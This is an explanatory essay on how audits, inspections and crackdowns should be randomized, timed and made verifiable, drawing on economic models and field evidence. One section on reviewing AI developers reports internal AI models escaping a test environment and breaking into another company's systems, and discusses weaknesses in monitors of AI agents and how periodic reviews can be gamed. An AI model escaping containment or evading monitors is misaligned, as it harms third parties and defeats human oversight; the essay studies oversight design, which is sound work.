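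Some good audit rules involve no chance. *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985) found that a cutoff rule is always at least as good as auditing returns at random regardless of what they report. With lump-sum taxes and fines, it is also the cheapest way to get truthful reports. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, showed that an efficient scheme can do without random audits exactly when the authority collects as a lender collects a debt, taking everything a person has up to a fixed amount and only that amount from anyone who has more. Nobody with more than the fixed amount then gains by reporting slightly less. If payments keep rising with wealth, some lower report is always worth trying, and an efficient authority audits at least some of these reports at random.

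### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

A public authority usually faces thousands of agents at once, and if they could reach more than one equilibrium, it can't count on getting the good one. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) looked for audit probabilities that do well even in the equilibrium that is worst for the authority. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can verify only some of the claims.

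In a small example, half the claimants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. A claimant who falsely asks for 2 loses 4 if audited, and each audit costs the authority 1. If the authority audits a share *p* of the larger claims, a claimant entitled to 1 expects 2 − 4*p* from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so the threshold is *p* = 1/4. Just above it, everyone tells the truth and the authority's payoff is close to 15/8. At exactly 1/4, these claimants are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie and the payoff drops to 1/4. No audit rate is best, because any rate above the threshold could be improved by lowering it slightly, but the payoff can fall sharply at the threshold itself, as it can at 0.2 in the shipment game.

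Das and colleagues gave a fast method for finding audit odds as close to optimal as the authority wants. They also proved that heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help an authority that commits to its odds, so Tsebelis's paradox doesn't arise here either.

Das and colleagues found that an authority gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of claims before it sets the odds of an audit, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. This is useful because outsiders can check fixed odds more easily than a complicated plan that depends on the claims. The best policy sometimes tolerates lying, because when nearly everyone qualifies for the top payment, auditing all those claims can cost more than overpaying the few who don't. These results come from a model with perfect audits and a very large population, supported by small simulations, and no agency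 has yet tested them on real claimants.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Security games apply commitment to guards and patrols. A defender with too few patrols announces its odds or reveals them through repetition, and an attacker watches before choosing a target. Das and colleagues note that the defender's inspection costs, unlike an auditor's, do not grow with the number of attackers. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose random times and places for road checkpoints and dog patrols.

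The draws are random but weighted. Suppose there are two terminals and one patrol. An attacker gains 6 from hitting terminal A unguarded, 2 from hitting terminal B unguarded, and nothing from a guarded target. If the police toss a fair coin to choose which terminal to guard, attacking A is worth 3 on average. If they guard A three quarters of the time, attacking either terminal is worth 1.5, and any other odds would give the attacker a better option. Officers improvising a schedule would struggle to keep to these odds, because people tend to fall into patterns when they try to be random.

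It is difficult to show that a system like this prevents attacks. If an airport would suffer one attack every fifty years on average without it, the chance of a decade without an attack would be about 82% even if the system did nothing. Evaluators can instead measure whether a schedule has become less predictable, ask security experts to judge it, or send mock attackers to look for gaps. These tests can show that an observer would struggle to plan around the patrols, but not that any real attacker tried or gave up. Seizures of weapons or drugs are ambiguous, since a better schedule might raise them by catching more people or lower them by deterring more. Field trials are more practical for fare inspections on trains, because evasion is common enough to compare schedules, but a schedule that works on fare dodgers may not work on a patient attacker with a single target.

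### Draws that outsiders can check

If outsiders can verify that the overseer followed the draw, they can notice when it skips a check. The simplest way to allow this is to hold the draw in public. In 2003 the Brazilian federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery for audits of their federal funds. The comptroller general's office held the draws in Brasília with the national lottery's equipment, and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. State capitals and the largest cities were not eligible. A typical draw selected 60 municipalities out of more than 5,000, and teams of auditors then examined the accounts, visited the building sites and talked to residents. The office published their reports, and researchers later used the lottery to measure how the audits affected corruption.

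A mayor could see that no official had picked his town, and that no official could have left it out as a favor. The comptroller could announce the result because the auditors were examining money that the town had already spent. In the shipment example, publishing Friday's draw on Monday would make the inspection useless, because the agent would know which boxes were safe. The draw has to come after the agent has acted, or stay secret until then. Brazil's rules later exempted recently audited towns from the next few draws. This spread the burden of audits, but it also gave those towns a period when they knew they would not be drawn, much like the days after an inspection has been used up.

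Election officials have a similar problem when they check a machine count by hand. In Colorado, counties first submit a fixed list of their ballots and the machine's reading of each one. Members of the public then roll ten-sided dice at an open meeting to produce a 20-digit number, called a seed. Officials feed the seed into a published formula that produces a list of ballots to inspect, and anyone can run the formula to get the same list. Counties must submit their records before the roll because a county that already knew the seed could correct the records of only the ballots that auditors would inspect.

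Gathering witnesses to roll dice for every shipment would be impractical. The overseer could instead use a cryptographic commitment, which works rather like a sealed envelope. The overseer chooses a long random number, keeps it secret, and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the number but nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding another number with the same hash is also infeasible, so the overseer can't change the number later.

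Each day, after the agent seals the box, the overseer combines the secret number with the box's serial number and that day's public lottery result. A fixed formula turns these into a value between 0 and 1, and the overseer opens the box if the value is below 0.21. The agent can't predict a check because it doesn't know the secret number. At the end of the month the overseer reveals the number, and the agent can check that it matches the fingerprint and recompute every decision.

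The lottery result stops the overseer from trying out thousands of secret numbers in advance and publishing the fingerprint of one that spares its friends. An overseer that dislikes what the record would show could still refuse to reveal the number, so the rules have to treat a refusal as a violation. The overseer also has to choose a new secret each month, because the agent could otherwise combine the revealed one with each day's lottery result to predict that day's checks. The method proves only which boxes the overseer should have opened, so an inspector can still open the right box and ignore a problem inside.

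### When "random" selection hides discretion

Suppose the overseer announces that it will check each of its ten agents with probability 0.21, but never checks four of them, who are its friends, and checks the other six with probability 0.35. The average is still 0.21, so the total number of checks looks right. If the friends know they are safe, they cheat every day, and the overseer's average loss rises from 0.84 to 8.84 a shipment. The other six are honest but are inspected more often than announced because of the favoritism. An overseer could also use a supposedly random check to harass a rival, and could say the choice was random if the rival complained.

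Even when the draw is fair, an official can exercise discretion before or after it. He can leave a friend off the list of eligible names, repeat the draw until he likes the result, or replace a selected firm on the grounds that it was closed that day. He can also send a junior inspector to one firm and a full team to another. The list, the replacement rule and the depth of each inspection therefore need to be set in advance, along with the odds.

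Unverifiable draws also hurt honest overseers. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the IRS had selected James Comey and Andrew McCabe, former heads of the FBI whom President Trump had attacked, for its most intensive audits, which are meant to be assigned at random. The IRS had picked about 5,000 of 153 million returns for Comey's year, or roughly one in 30,000, and about 8,000 of 154 million for McCabe's. A government watchdog investigated and found no evidence of misconduct in the selection. But the draw had taken place inside the agency, so the two men couldn't check it themselves.

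## Random or scheduled: the timing of checks

An overseer that can commit to a rule and prove it followed the draw still has to decide how to spread its checks over time. The shipment example doesn't show this problem, because opening Tuesday's box reveals nothing about Monday's. Many real checks also reveal past behavior. An inspector who finds mold behind a restaurant's fridge learns about months of cleaning, and a kitchen that lets its standards slip in March may still be dirty in June. How carefully the staff clean today therefore depends on how soon they expect the next visit.

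Most checks follow one of three timing rules. With fixed dates, the overseer announces each check in advance, such as every June 1. With a constant chance, a check is equally likely every day, however recent the last one was. With a changing chance, the likelihood depends on the time since the last check. A law that calls for an unannounced visit about once a year usually produces a changing chance, because an inspector is much more likely to return after fourteen months than within one.

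### Just after a check and just before one

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, compared these rules in a model of a firm whose quality is either high or low and switches at random. Effort makes high quality more likely. The public learns the true quality only when a regulator inspects and publishes the result. There are no fines, but the firm earns more when the public thinks better of it.

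Effort today pays off only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. Let λ be the rate at which the effect of past effort wears off, *r* the rate at which the firm discounts the future, and *k* the cost of effort relative to the value of a perfect reputation. The firm keeps up full effort if and only if, at every moment,

average of *e*<sup>−(*r* + λ)*t*</sup> ≥ *k*(*r* + λ)/λ

where *t* is the time until the next inspection. Suppose λ is 1 per year, *r* is 10% per year and *k* is 0.2. The left side, which measures the firm's incentive, is 1 when the inspector is at the door, 0.33 when the inspection is a year away and 0.11 when it is two years away. It must never fall below 0.22.

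| Timing rule | Incentive just after a check | Highest incentive before the next check | Average gap between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.4 years |
| Constant chance, about 0.6% a week | 0.22 | 0.22 | 3.2 years |
| Changing chance: none for six months, then a 21% chance of an immediate check, then about 0.6% a week | 0.22 | 0.38 | 3.1 years |

Under a fixed schedule, the firm has the least incentive to work on the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. Inspections have to be frequent enough to keep it working even then, so the incentive is larger than necessary on every other day, and more than four times as large as necessary on the eve of an inspection. Inspecting with the same probability every day gives the firm just enough incentive throughout, so it requires fewer than half as many inspections. The firm keeps working after an inspection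 because another could follow soon, so inspections that come close together serve a purpose even though they look wasteful.

If the regulator wants only effort, a constant chance of a check is therefore the cheapest rule, unless the regulator's discount rate exceeds *r* + λ, here 110% a year. A regulator that impatient cares mainly about delaying the next expense, which fixed dates do best.

A regulator may also want to know a firm's quality so that it can steer pupils to good schools or ground an unsafe aircraft. Inspecting again after a week would tell it almost nothing new. Its uncertainty grows quickly at first and then levels off, so it has good reason to wait, but not indefinitely. Varas and colleagues proved that the best plan then takes one of two forms. Either the next inspection has a fixed date, or the firm gets a quiet period, with some chance of a check on the day that period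 ends and a constant chance afterwards, as in the last row of the table. A regulator with many firms could run the second plan by leaving recently inspected firms on one list and drawing at random from a second list of all the others.

Fixed inspection dates are best if the firm would work hard anyway, since inspections then serve only to inform the regulator. They are also best when information is valuable and inspections are cheap, because the regulator will inspect often enough for its own purposes to keep the firm working too. Random timing is better when inspections are expensive, when effort costs the firm a lot, or when quality changes so fast that a firm could neglect its work for months and put everything right the day before a scheduled visit.

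The main model leaves out fines and assumes that the regulator learns nothing about quality between inspections. Varas and colleagues expect fines to shift the balance towards fixed dates, because a firm fined for low quality needs less incentive from inspections. When accidents or complaints can reveal low quality, they find that the regulator should inspect firms with poor reputations more often. They consider only inspection plans that keep the firm at full effort all the time.

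### When fixed dates are cheaper

Fixed inspection dates can also be the better way to motivate an agent, even if the overseer has no other use for the information. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Working raises the rate of breakthroughs by λ<sub>G</sub>, and shirking causes breakdowns at a rate λ<sub>B</sub>. In the simplest version, an inspection reveals any shirking since the start, and the overseer fires an agent who has shirked. If λ<sub>G</sub> is larger than λ<sub>B</sub>, the cheapest way to keep the agent working is to inspect at regular intervals. If λ<sub>B</sub> is larger, the cheapest way is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If they are equal, the two rules cost the same.

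An inspection takes place only if the project is still running. Suppose a researcher needs a year of work on average to make a discovery and cannot make it without working. His salary is the same whether he works or idles, and it ends with the discovery, so he has a reason to idle. With a discount rate of 10% a year, an inspection about every 50 weeks is enough to keep him working. By the first inspection date, 61% of hard-working researchers will have finished and won't need inspecting, while an idle one will certainly still be there. Random inspections with a constant chance of occurring, averaging one a year, would also keep him working, but they would cost the overseer 68% more over the life of the project because more of them would fall on researchers who were about to succeed.

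The opposite holds for a bank manager whose main job is to avoid a collapse. Suppose that taking hidden risks earns her six times as much a year as careful management, but ruins the bank after five years on average. A distant inspection hardly worries a reckless manager, since the bank may fail before it comes, so the overseer would like to put much of the risk of inspection early on. But if all of it came early, a manager who got through that period would know she was safe. A constant chance of inspection avoids this problem. At the same 10% discount rate, fixed inspections would have to come every 2.3 years to deter her from taking hidden risks, whereas random ones could average one every 3.3 years.

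Real inspections can miss things. If shirking leaves traces only some of the time, an agent who passed last week will probably pass again this week, which gives the overseer a new reason to space out its checks. Regular intervals remain best for the researcher, and they are also best for the bank manager if inspections are unreliable enough. If inspections are more reliable, the best plan for the manager is a period without checks, then a possible check, and then a constant chance of one. Varas and colleagues found the same pattern for a different reason.

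In all these cases the agent cannot remove old traces by working hard later. Ball and Knoepfle also considered agents who can, as a student can make up for an idle term by cramming before the exam. Let δ be the rate at which shirking leaves traces and ρ the rate at which later work removes them. A constant chance is the best rule whenever

ρ + λ<sub>G</sub> ≥ δ + λ<sub>B</sub>

If the agent's effort doesn't affect how long the project lasts, the condition is that work removes traces of shirking at least as fast as shirking creates them. An overseer choosing between fixed and random dates should therefore consider how much an agent could put right in the last week before a check. A dirty kitchen is easy to clean in that time, but falsified accounts may be hard to repair.

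Voluntary reporting can also favor fixed inspection dates. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) studied agents who can admit that they have fallen out of compliance. The overseer gets the most compliance by inspecting on a regular cycle and suspending inspections while an agent has a reported problem.

Some projects allow only one check. In *Midterm Review*, Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked when that check should happen if the employer cannot pay large bonuses and must reward good work partly with better prospects. The employer learns almost nothing from a very early review, which does more harm than good. A very late review draws on plenty of evidence but leaves little future work to offer as a reward. The researchers found that choosing the date at random can ease this tradeoff.

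### Air monitors with a public calendar

The US government has run something close to a test of fixed dates. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in the air. Counties that exceed them face stricter rules for factories and can lose highway funding if the problem persists. Measuring particles has mostly required collecting filters by hand. According to the EPA's 1993 figures, this cost about $41,000 a year at a site that measured daily and $21,000 at one that measured every sixth day.

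Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of the monitors followed the six-day cycle, and the EPA published the dates before each year began. The cycle has the statistical advantage of falling on each day of the week in turn, and it avoids the administrative cost of random dates. But its averages are representative only if nobody changes their behavior to suit the calendar.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared measured and unmeasured days using satellite readings, which cover both. Around sites that measure once every six days, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on measured days, roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, but there was almost no gap when the same county had recently had clean air.

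Sites that measured every day showed no such pattern, and the gap disappeared after a site's monitor closed, so a natural six-day rhythm in traffic or industry is a very unlikely explanation. The closures also suggest that polluters were cutting pollution on measured days rather than moving it to the days in between.

Local governments seem to have taken part. Zou examined public bad-air warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, from 346 cities and metropolitan areas. A warning was 10% more likely on a day when the monitors were running. Counties with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and so can adjust their output, were also more likely to have large gaps. The satellite takes only one reading a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures the whole column of air instead of the air people breathe. These limitations apply equally to measured and unmeasured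 days, so the comparison between them is still sound.

Random dates would keep an agent from knowing the schedule in advance, but they would not be enough where the agent controls the equipment, because it could still switch off the monitor on days of its choosing. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors tended to stop sampling on days when local governments had forecast bad air. A suspect monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less often on those days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns.

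### Nursing homes that know roughly when

Few inspectors publish their schedules, but many visit at fairly regular intervals. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the time since the last visit predicts the next one well for American mines, public housing, drug factories and New York restaurants. They then looked closely at nursing homes, where federal rules require an unannounced inspection of each home at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. They found that 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, and that the chance of a visit is close to zero until about week 35.

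Nursing homes are unusually easy to study between inspections because they report daily staffing from payroll records, and Medicare data show when patients die. Gandhi and colleagues combined staffing with measures such as the use of antipsychotic drugs into an index of effort. Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check whether the home had fixed its problems. It then fell to a low level and rose again as the next inspection approached. Patients' four-week survival rose and fell in the same pattern.

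Patients' predicted survival, based on their condition before admission, barely changed over the cycle, so the homes were probably not admitting healthier patients late in the cycle. Effort also started to rise sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, which supports the view that homes were responding to the risk of a visit.

The first few percentage points of weekly inspection risk raised effort more than later ones did, so spreading the same number of inspections evenly should produce more effort overall. Gandhi and colleagues built a model of how homes choose their effort and used it to simulate three timing rules, each with about one inspection every 53 weeks.

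| Timing rule | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Share of uncertainty about quality removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current practice | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant chance | 978 | 54.8% |

A constant chance of inspection saves 92 more lives a year than current practice, about as many as 10% more inspections would. The regulator loses a little information because some homes go a long time without a visit. For that loss to outweigh the benefit, the regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year. The concern for information favors fixed dates in Varas and colleagues' model, but it has only a small effect in this setting.

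These figures come from a simulation, and no state has yet tried a constant chance of inspection. Trying it would require a change in the rules, because with an average gap of 53 weeks, nearly three in ten gaps would exceed the 15 months now allowed. A regulator could keep an upper limit, but homes nearing it would again know that a visit was coming.

### Drivers and fish vendors who learn

Field experiments can show whether predictability itself weakens enforcement. Banerjee, Duflo, Keniston and Singh worked with the police in Rajasthan, India, on a campaign against drunk driving. They randomly assigned some police stations to keep their checkpoint at the one location the police thought best, and others to rotate it among three. They also varied how often the checkpoints ran. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had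 no significant effect.

Drivers probably learned where the police were and took other roads, which is the explanation that best fits the data. But rotation also puts police on roads they would otherwise never have checked, and comparing rotating with fixed checkpoints doesn't show how much of the benefit came from this and how much from being harder to predict. The distinction hardly matters to a police chief choosing between the two policies. But anyone applying the result to an overseer that already covers everything, and can vary only the timing, needs to know how much unpredictability contributed by itself.

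Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak varied the timing of visits more directly, by randomizing how predictable and how frequent inspections were in Chilean fish markets. The inspectors were enforcing Chile's ban on selling hake, a popular fish, for a month each year so that stocks can recover. The researchers measured illegal sales by sending mystery shoppers, who posed as ordinary customers, so the data could include sales that vendors had hidden from inspectors.

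Unpredictable visits worked better than predictable ones. More frequent visits were also less effective, contrary to both timing models above. In those models the agent knows the rule from the start, so extra checks can only increase the threat. The vendors had to learn how enforcement worked, and they learned more from each visit, including which loopholes the inspectors would accept. An overseer that doubles its visits without varying them may be training the agents to evade it. A campaign to inform consumers about the ban was almost as cost-effective as the inspections, and vendors could not get around it by learning the inspectors' habits.

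### Reviews of AI developers and platforms

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems have begun to let outsiders examine how they use those systems internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe reviews in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually on its premises. They list four approaches to timing:

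- ad hoc reviews, when the developer chooses
- periodic reviews, at regular intervals
- event-based reviews, after an incident or a major change
- unannounced reviews, when the evaluator chooses

The early cases were ad hoc or event-based. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown ones. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

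Ad hoc reviews give a developer little reason to behave well between them, because they can be delayed until everything is in order. Event-based reviews respond to trouble that has already come to light. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because AI systems change so quickly that a finding may soon be out of date. This would also avoid having to choose dates. They propose periodic reviews, with follow-up after incidents, only as a temporary substitute.

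The timing models suggest where that substitute would be weakest. A developer cannot redesign its monitoring system in the week before a scheduled review, so a periodic check of the design could work well. But the developer could easily clear a backlog of unread alerts in that week, and only an unannounced visit would be likely to find the backlog. Continuous access removes the gaps between checks, but a small team still can't read every log, so the developer may learn which logs the team tends to open.

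The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish reports on their own content moderation every six months. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds to an auditor, who checks either every third round or four rounds chosen at random. In the main comparison, the company knows which rounds will be checked under both schedules.

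In one simulated strategy, the company reported truthfully in the audited rounds and added five percentage points in all the others. The auditor saw no discrepancy under either the regular or the random schedule, because the company knew the result of the random draw and could work around those dates just as easily. The strategy stopped producing clean audits only when the auditor kept the draw private.

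A short calculation separates the effect of coverage from that of secrecy. Suppose the auditor checks four of twelve rounds and always recognizes a false figure. A company that knows the dates can falsify the other eight reports and never be caught. If it has to choose eight rounds without knowing the draw, it escapes only when the auditor happens to pick exactly the four honest ones, a chance of 1 in 495. With a single false report it still escapes two times in three. As with the shipments, random checks catch a habit far more reliably than a single violation. (The calculation assumes that the company cannot find out the draw in advance, a separate problem when the agent is looking for signs of it.)

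Increasing checks after a discrepancy did not help against this strategy either. Burnat and Davidson included an auditor who starts with two announced rounds and checks every later round after finding a discrepancy. The company was honest in the two announced rounds, so the closer scrutiny never began. The benchmark is a stress test of strategies its designers chose and does not estimate how often real platforms use them.

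Even an auditor that checks every round can miss exaggeration if the company controls how many cases each reported figure is based on. The simulated auditor allows for sampling error. For a reported rate near 50%, its margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases but almost 10 with 100, so it catches a company that exaggerates by 5 points in the first case but not the second. To prevent this, one of the benchmark's policies flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases.

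## Crackdowns: concentrating checks to end widespread violation

Spreading checks evenly works only if there are enough of them. Suppose each of 100 drivers speeds unless the chance of a check reaches a deterrence threshold of 0.2, and the police can check ten cars a day. If they draw the ten from all the drivers, everyone faces odds of 0.1 and all 100 speed. If they pick 50 drivers, tell them so and draw all ten cars from that group, those 50 face odds of 0.2 and slow down. The same ten checks now deter 50 drivers instead of none. (In practice the odds should again be slightly above the threshold.)

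A crackdown, as in this example, concentrates checks in one place or for a limited time, well above the usual rate. Unlike a surprise inspection, it has to be public, because a driver who doesn't know which half he is in has to assume the average 0.1 chance of being checked, and will speed. But the police still have to hide which ten of the 50 cars they will check, or the other 40 drivers will speed.

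### How much to announce

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applied this reasoning to exams. Suppose a teacher can ask ten questions on a course of 100 topics, and a pupil will study a topic only if it has at least a 0.2 chance of coming up. If all the topics are equally likely, each has a 0.1 chance and the pupil studies nothing. If the teacher announces that the questions will come from 50 named topics, the chance for each rises to 0.2 and the pupil learns those 50. A quicker pupil, who will study for a chance of 0.08, learns all 100 topics without the announcement but only 50 with it. Lazear concluded that teachers should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what will be tested.

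Lazear's scheme leaves part of the material out of bounds. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, looked for the best plan without that restriction. In their model, a driver who gains *x* from speeding and faces a penalty *T* with probability *p* speeds if *x* is greater than *pT*. If *F*(*x*) is the share of drivers who gain *x* or less, the share who speed is

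1 − *F*(*pT*)

The best plan depends on how this share falls as *p* rises. If each further step in the odds deters fewer drivers than the step before, the police should treat everyone alike. If over some range each step deters more drivers than the last, a crackdown is better for at least some budgets. With ten checks and 100 drivers, three different populations give these results:

| Odds needed to deter the drivers | Deterred if everyone faces 0.1 | Deterred if half face 0.2 and half face zero | Most that ten checks can deter |
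|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for all 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.05 for 60, 0.2 for 40 | 60 | 50 | 73 |
| 0.05 for 60, 0.1 for 30, 0.2 for 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

In the mixed population with 60 cautious drivers and 40 bolder ones, the best plan is to check a third of the drivers at odds of 0.2 and the rest at 0.05. Leaving the rest unchecked would miss an easy chance to deter the cautious drivers among them. A teacher could similarly tell pupils that some topics are less likely to come up but still might.

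Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police almost never need more than two groups, however the gains are distributed. They also found that police with a slightly larger budget should enlarge the crackdown group without changing the odds of a check in either group. In the original example, the police should use an eleventh check to add five drivers to the group of 50, since raising the odds for drivers who already obey would achieve nothing.

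People can be assigned to groups arbitrarily, which is what "random" means in the paper's title. The extra deterrence comes from the unequal odds of being checked, so in this model a permanent crackdown on one road would work as well as a rotating one. Eeckhout and colleagues suggest that police rotate crackdowns mainly to share the burden fairly.

The model also assumes that drivers can't easily leave the crackdown group. If 25 of the 50 could freely switch to an unchecked road, the police would deter only the 25 who stayed. Drivers in Rajasthan probably switched roads in this way when the police kept drunk-driving checkpoints at fixed sites. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that drivers need time to learn where the police are, and that the police may be able to use that delay to concentrate on the most productive site. An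 intensive crackdown could then work for a while even on a road that drivers can avoid.

Crackdowns are also hard to commit to. When a crackdown works, officers catch hardly anyone on the targeted road, while drivers elsewhere speed freely. Officers who want to write tickets would rather move to the other roads, and drivers who expect this will not believe the announcement.

### Announced speed checks in Belgium

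Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders ran a program much like the model. They announced in newspapers, on the radio and online that they would check speeds on a particular section of highway during a specified six-hour period. They did not reveal the direction of traffic, the exact hours or the location of the hidden radar machine. The machine ran for about three of the six hours and covered one of the two directions, so a driver's chance of passing it while it was on was about a quarter. Without an announcement, the chance was below 2%.

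Eeckhout and colleagues studied the records of about 6.5 million vehicles from 2000 to 2003. The police fixed the schedule at least a month ahead and tried to make it as random as possible. Past speeding on a road did not predict an announcement. Drivers on announced and unannounced days should therefore have been similar, apart from differences such as traffic and season that the researchers could adjust for.

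Announcements led to a 5–15.5% reduction in the share of drivers speeding on one of the two main highways and an 8–18.7% reduction on the other, depending on the adjustments. These effects are modest given how much the risk of a check rose. On the second highway, that risk went from 1.7% to 24%, but the share of vehicles speeding, adjusted for traffic and season, fell only from about 5% to 4.5%. Most of the speeders either hadn't heard the announcement or needed a much bigger threat to slow down.

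The data match a more specific prediction of the model, that a police force with extra resources should announce more checks and keep the odds during each one the same. The police had an annual limit on tickets, which rose from about 34,000 in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002 for administrative reasons. Announced checks rose from 66 to 337, while the odds during an announced check stayed at about a quarter. The limit on tickets also strengthens the case for crackdowns. Fewer drivers speed where checks are common, and the police rarely check where more of them speed, so a crackdown tends to use up fewer tickets than equal checks would.

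The data can't show whether a crackdown was the best plan, though, because that depends on how many drivers would slow down at each level of risk between the two the police used, and nobody observed those levels. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that 10,000 more tickets would stop about 4,000 drivers from speeding, but their estimates for individual highways range from under 1,000 to over 10,000.

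### How violation sustains itself

In many settings, unlike in those examples, each violator's odds of being caught fall as the number of violators rises, because dealing with each violation takes staff time. Violation by everyone can then be stable, as it was for the ten cheating agents whose overseer could pursue only one a day.

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report for the US Department of Justice, explains this with a parking lot. Each day 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and parking illegally in spaces meant for shoppers, at the risk of a $30 ticket. One ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If *k* commuters park illegally, and *k* is at least 100, the expected fine is

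30 × 100/*k* = 3,000/*k*

When all 1,000 drivers park illegally, the expected fine is only $3, so nobody has a reason to pay $10 to park legally. When fewer than 300 do, the expected fine is more than $10, so parking legally is cheaper. The same lot with the same ticket-writer can therefore settle at full violation or full compliance. The tipping point between them is 300 violators. Above it, violation spreads because each additional violator makes violating safer for the others. Kleiman calls this enforcement swamping.

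The authority could hire more ticket-writers:

| Ticket-writers | Expected fine if all 1,000 park illegally | What commuters do | Total fines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | Keep parking illegally | $3,000 |
| 3 | $9 | Keep parking illegally | $9,000 |
| 4 | $12 | Start to comply | $12,000, falling towards zero |
| 10 | $30 | Start to comply, probably sooner | $30,000, falling towards zero |

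Three ticket-writers triple the fines for as long as they stay, but they free no spaces. With four, complying becomes cheaper than parking illegally, and each commuter who complies raises the risk of a fine for the rest. When 200 have switched, the expected fine for the other 800 is $15. Once fewer than 300 are parking illegally, the extra ticket-writers can leave and one can maintain the new equilibrium.

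Making a ticket certain may cost less overall than moderately raising the risk of one, because people notice certainty sooner. A commuter used to a one-in-ten chance of a ticket would expect three in a row only once in a thousand times, so three straight tickets are a clear sign that the risk has changed. The number of fines rises before it falls, so an authority that judges the policy by its first week may abandon it too early.

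The new equilibrium could still break down if more than 300 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same morning and swamped the one ticket-writer again. Kleiman thinks this is unlikely without a meeting or a conspiracy.

### Replacing the lottery with a list

The authority may be able to end widespread violation without extra staff. It could tell its one ticket-writer to start at the front of the lot every day. The first 100 cars would then be certain to get a ticket, so their owners would learn to park elsewhere or pay. Each space they left empty would let the ticket-writer reach one more car, and the zone of certain punishment would gradually spread to the back. Signs announcing the zone would speed this up.

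Kleiman describes a two-person version in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one of them. If it picks a violator at random, each expects to pay $7.50 when both violate, so both do. If it announces that it will punish Al if he violates, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too, and the authority punishes nobody.

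Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer tested the idea with game theory and computer simulations. According to their abstract, quoted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), concentrating sanctions in this way can tip a system out of widespread violation with less punishment than random enforcement requires, especially after a warning.

Picking violators at random is part of the problem here because it lets them share the risk. The same remedy would work for the ten cheating agents. If the overseer published a list and always pursued the cheat nearest the top, the first agent would face certain punishment and turn honest, then the second, and so on. Without the list, at least six would have to turn honest at once.

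The order of the list matters if someone on it can't be deterred. Suppose one of the ten cheats whatever the penalty. If he were at the top of the list, he would use up the overseer's one punishment every day, so the overseer would never get to the other nine and they could cheat safely. If he were at the bottom, he would be the only one to cheat, and the overseer could punish him every day.

A list works only if the overseer can see who is cheating. Commuters' cars are in plain view, and the overseer of the ten agents knows by evening who cheated. If an overseer has to open boxes to find violations and can open ten of every hundred, each cheat's risk is 10% whether there are five cheats or fifty. Fewer violations would not raise the risk for the remaining cheats, so the effect of a crackdown would probably end when the extra checks do.

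### How long deterrence lasts

Kleiman's model predicts that violations will stay low after a successful crackdown ends. Other theories predict only a delay, known as residual deterrence, before violations return.

In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns. Offending appeared to fall at first in 15 of them, but the effect usually began to fade, sometimes while the extra policing continued. In several cases offending stayed lower for a while after the extra policing ended. Fading during a crackdown is hard to reconcile with tipping, since the falling number of offenders should have raised the risk for those who remained. Case studies are weak evidence either way, because police tend to crack down when crime is unusually high and likely to fall on its own.

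Sherman recommended publicizing crackdowns heavily and ending them secretly, so that offenders would go on overestimating the risk, but warned that overusing this bluff could make it less effective. Kleiman objects to bluffing because an empty threat makes the next one less believable, and the lost credibility may also hurt other agencies. Neither Eeckhout and colleagues' model nor Kleiman's depends on offenders misjudging their odds of being caught.

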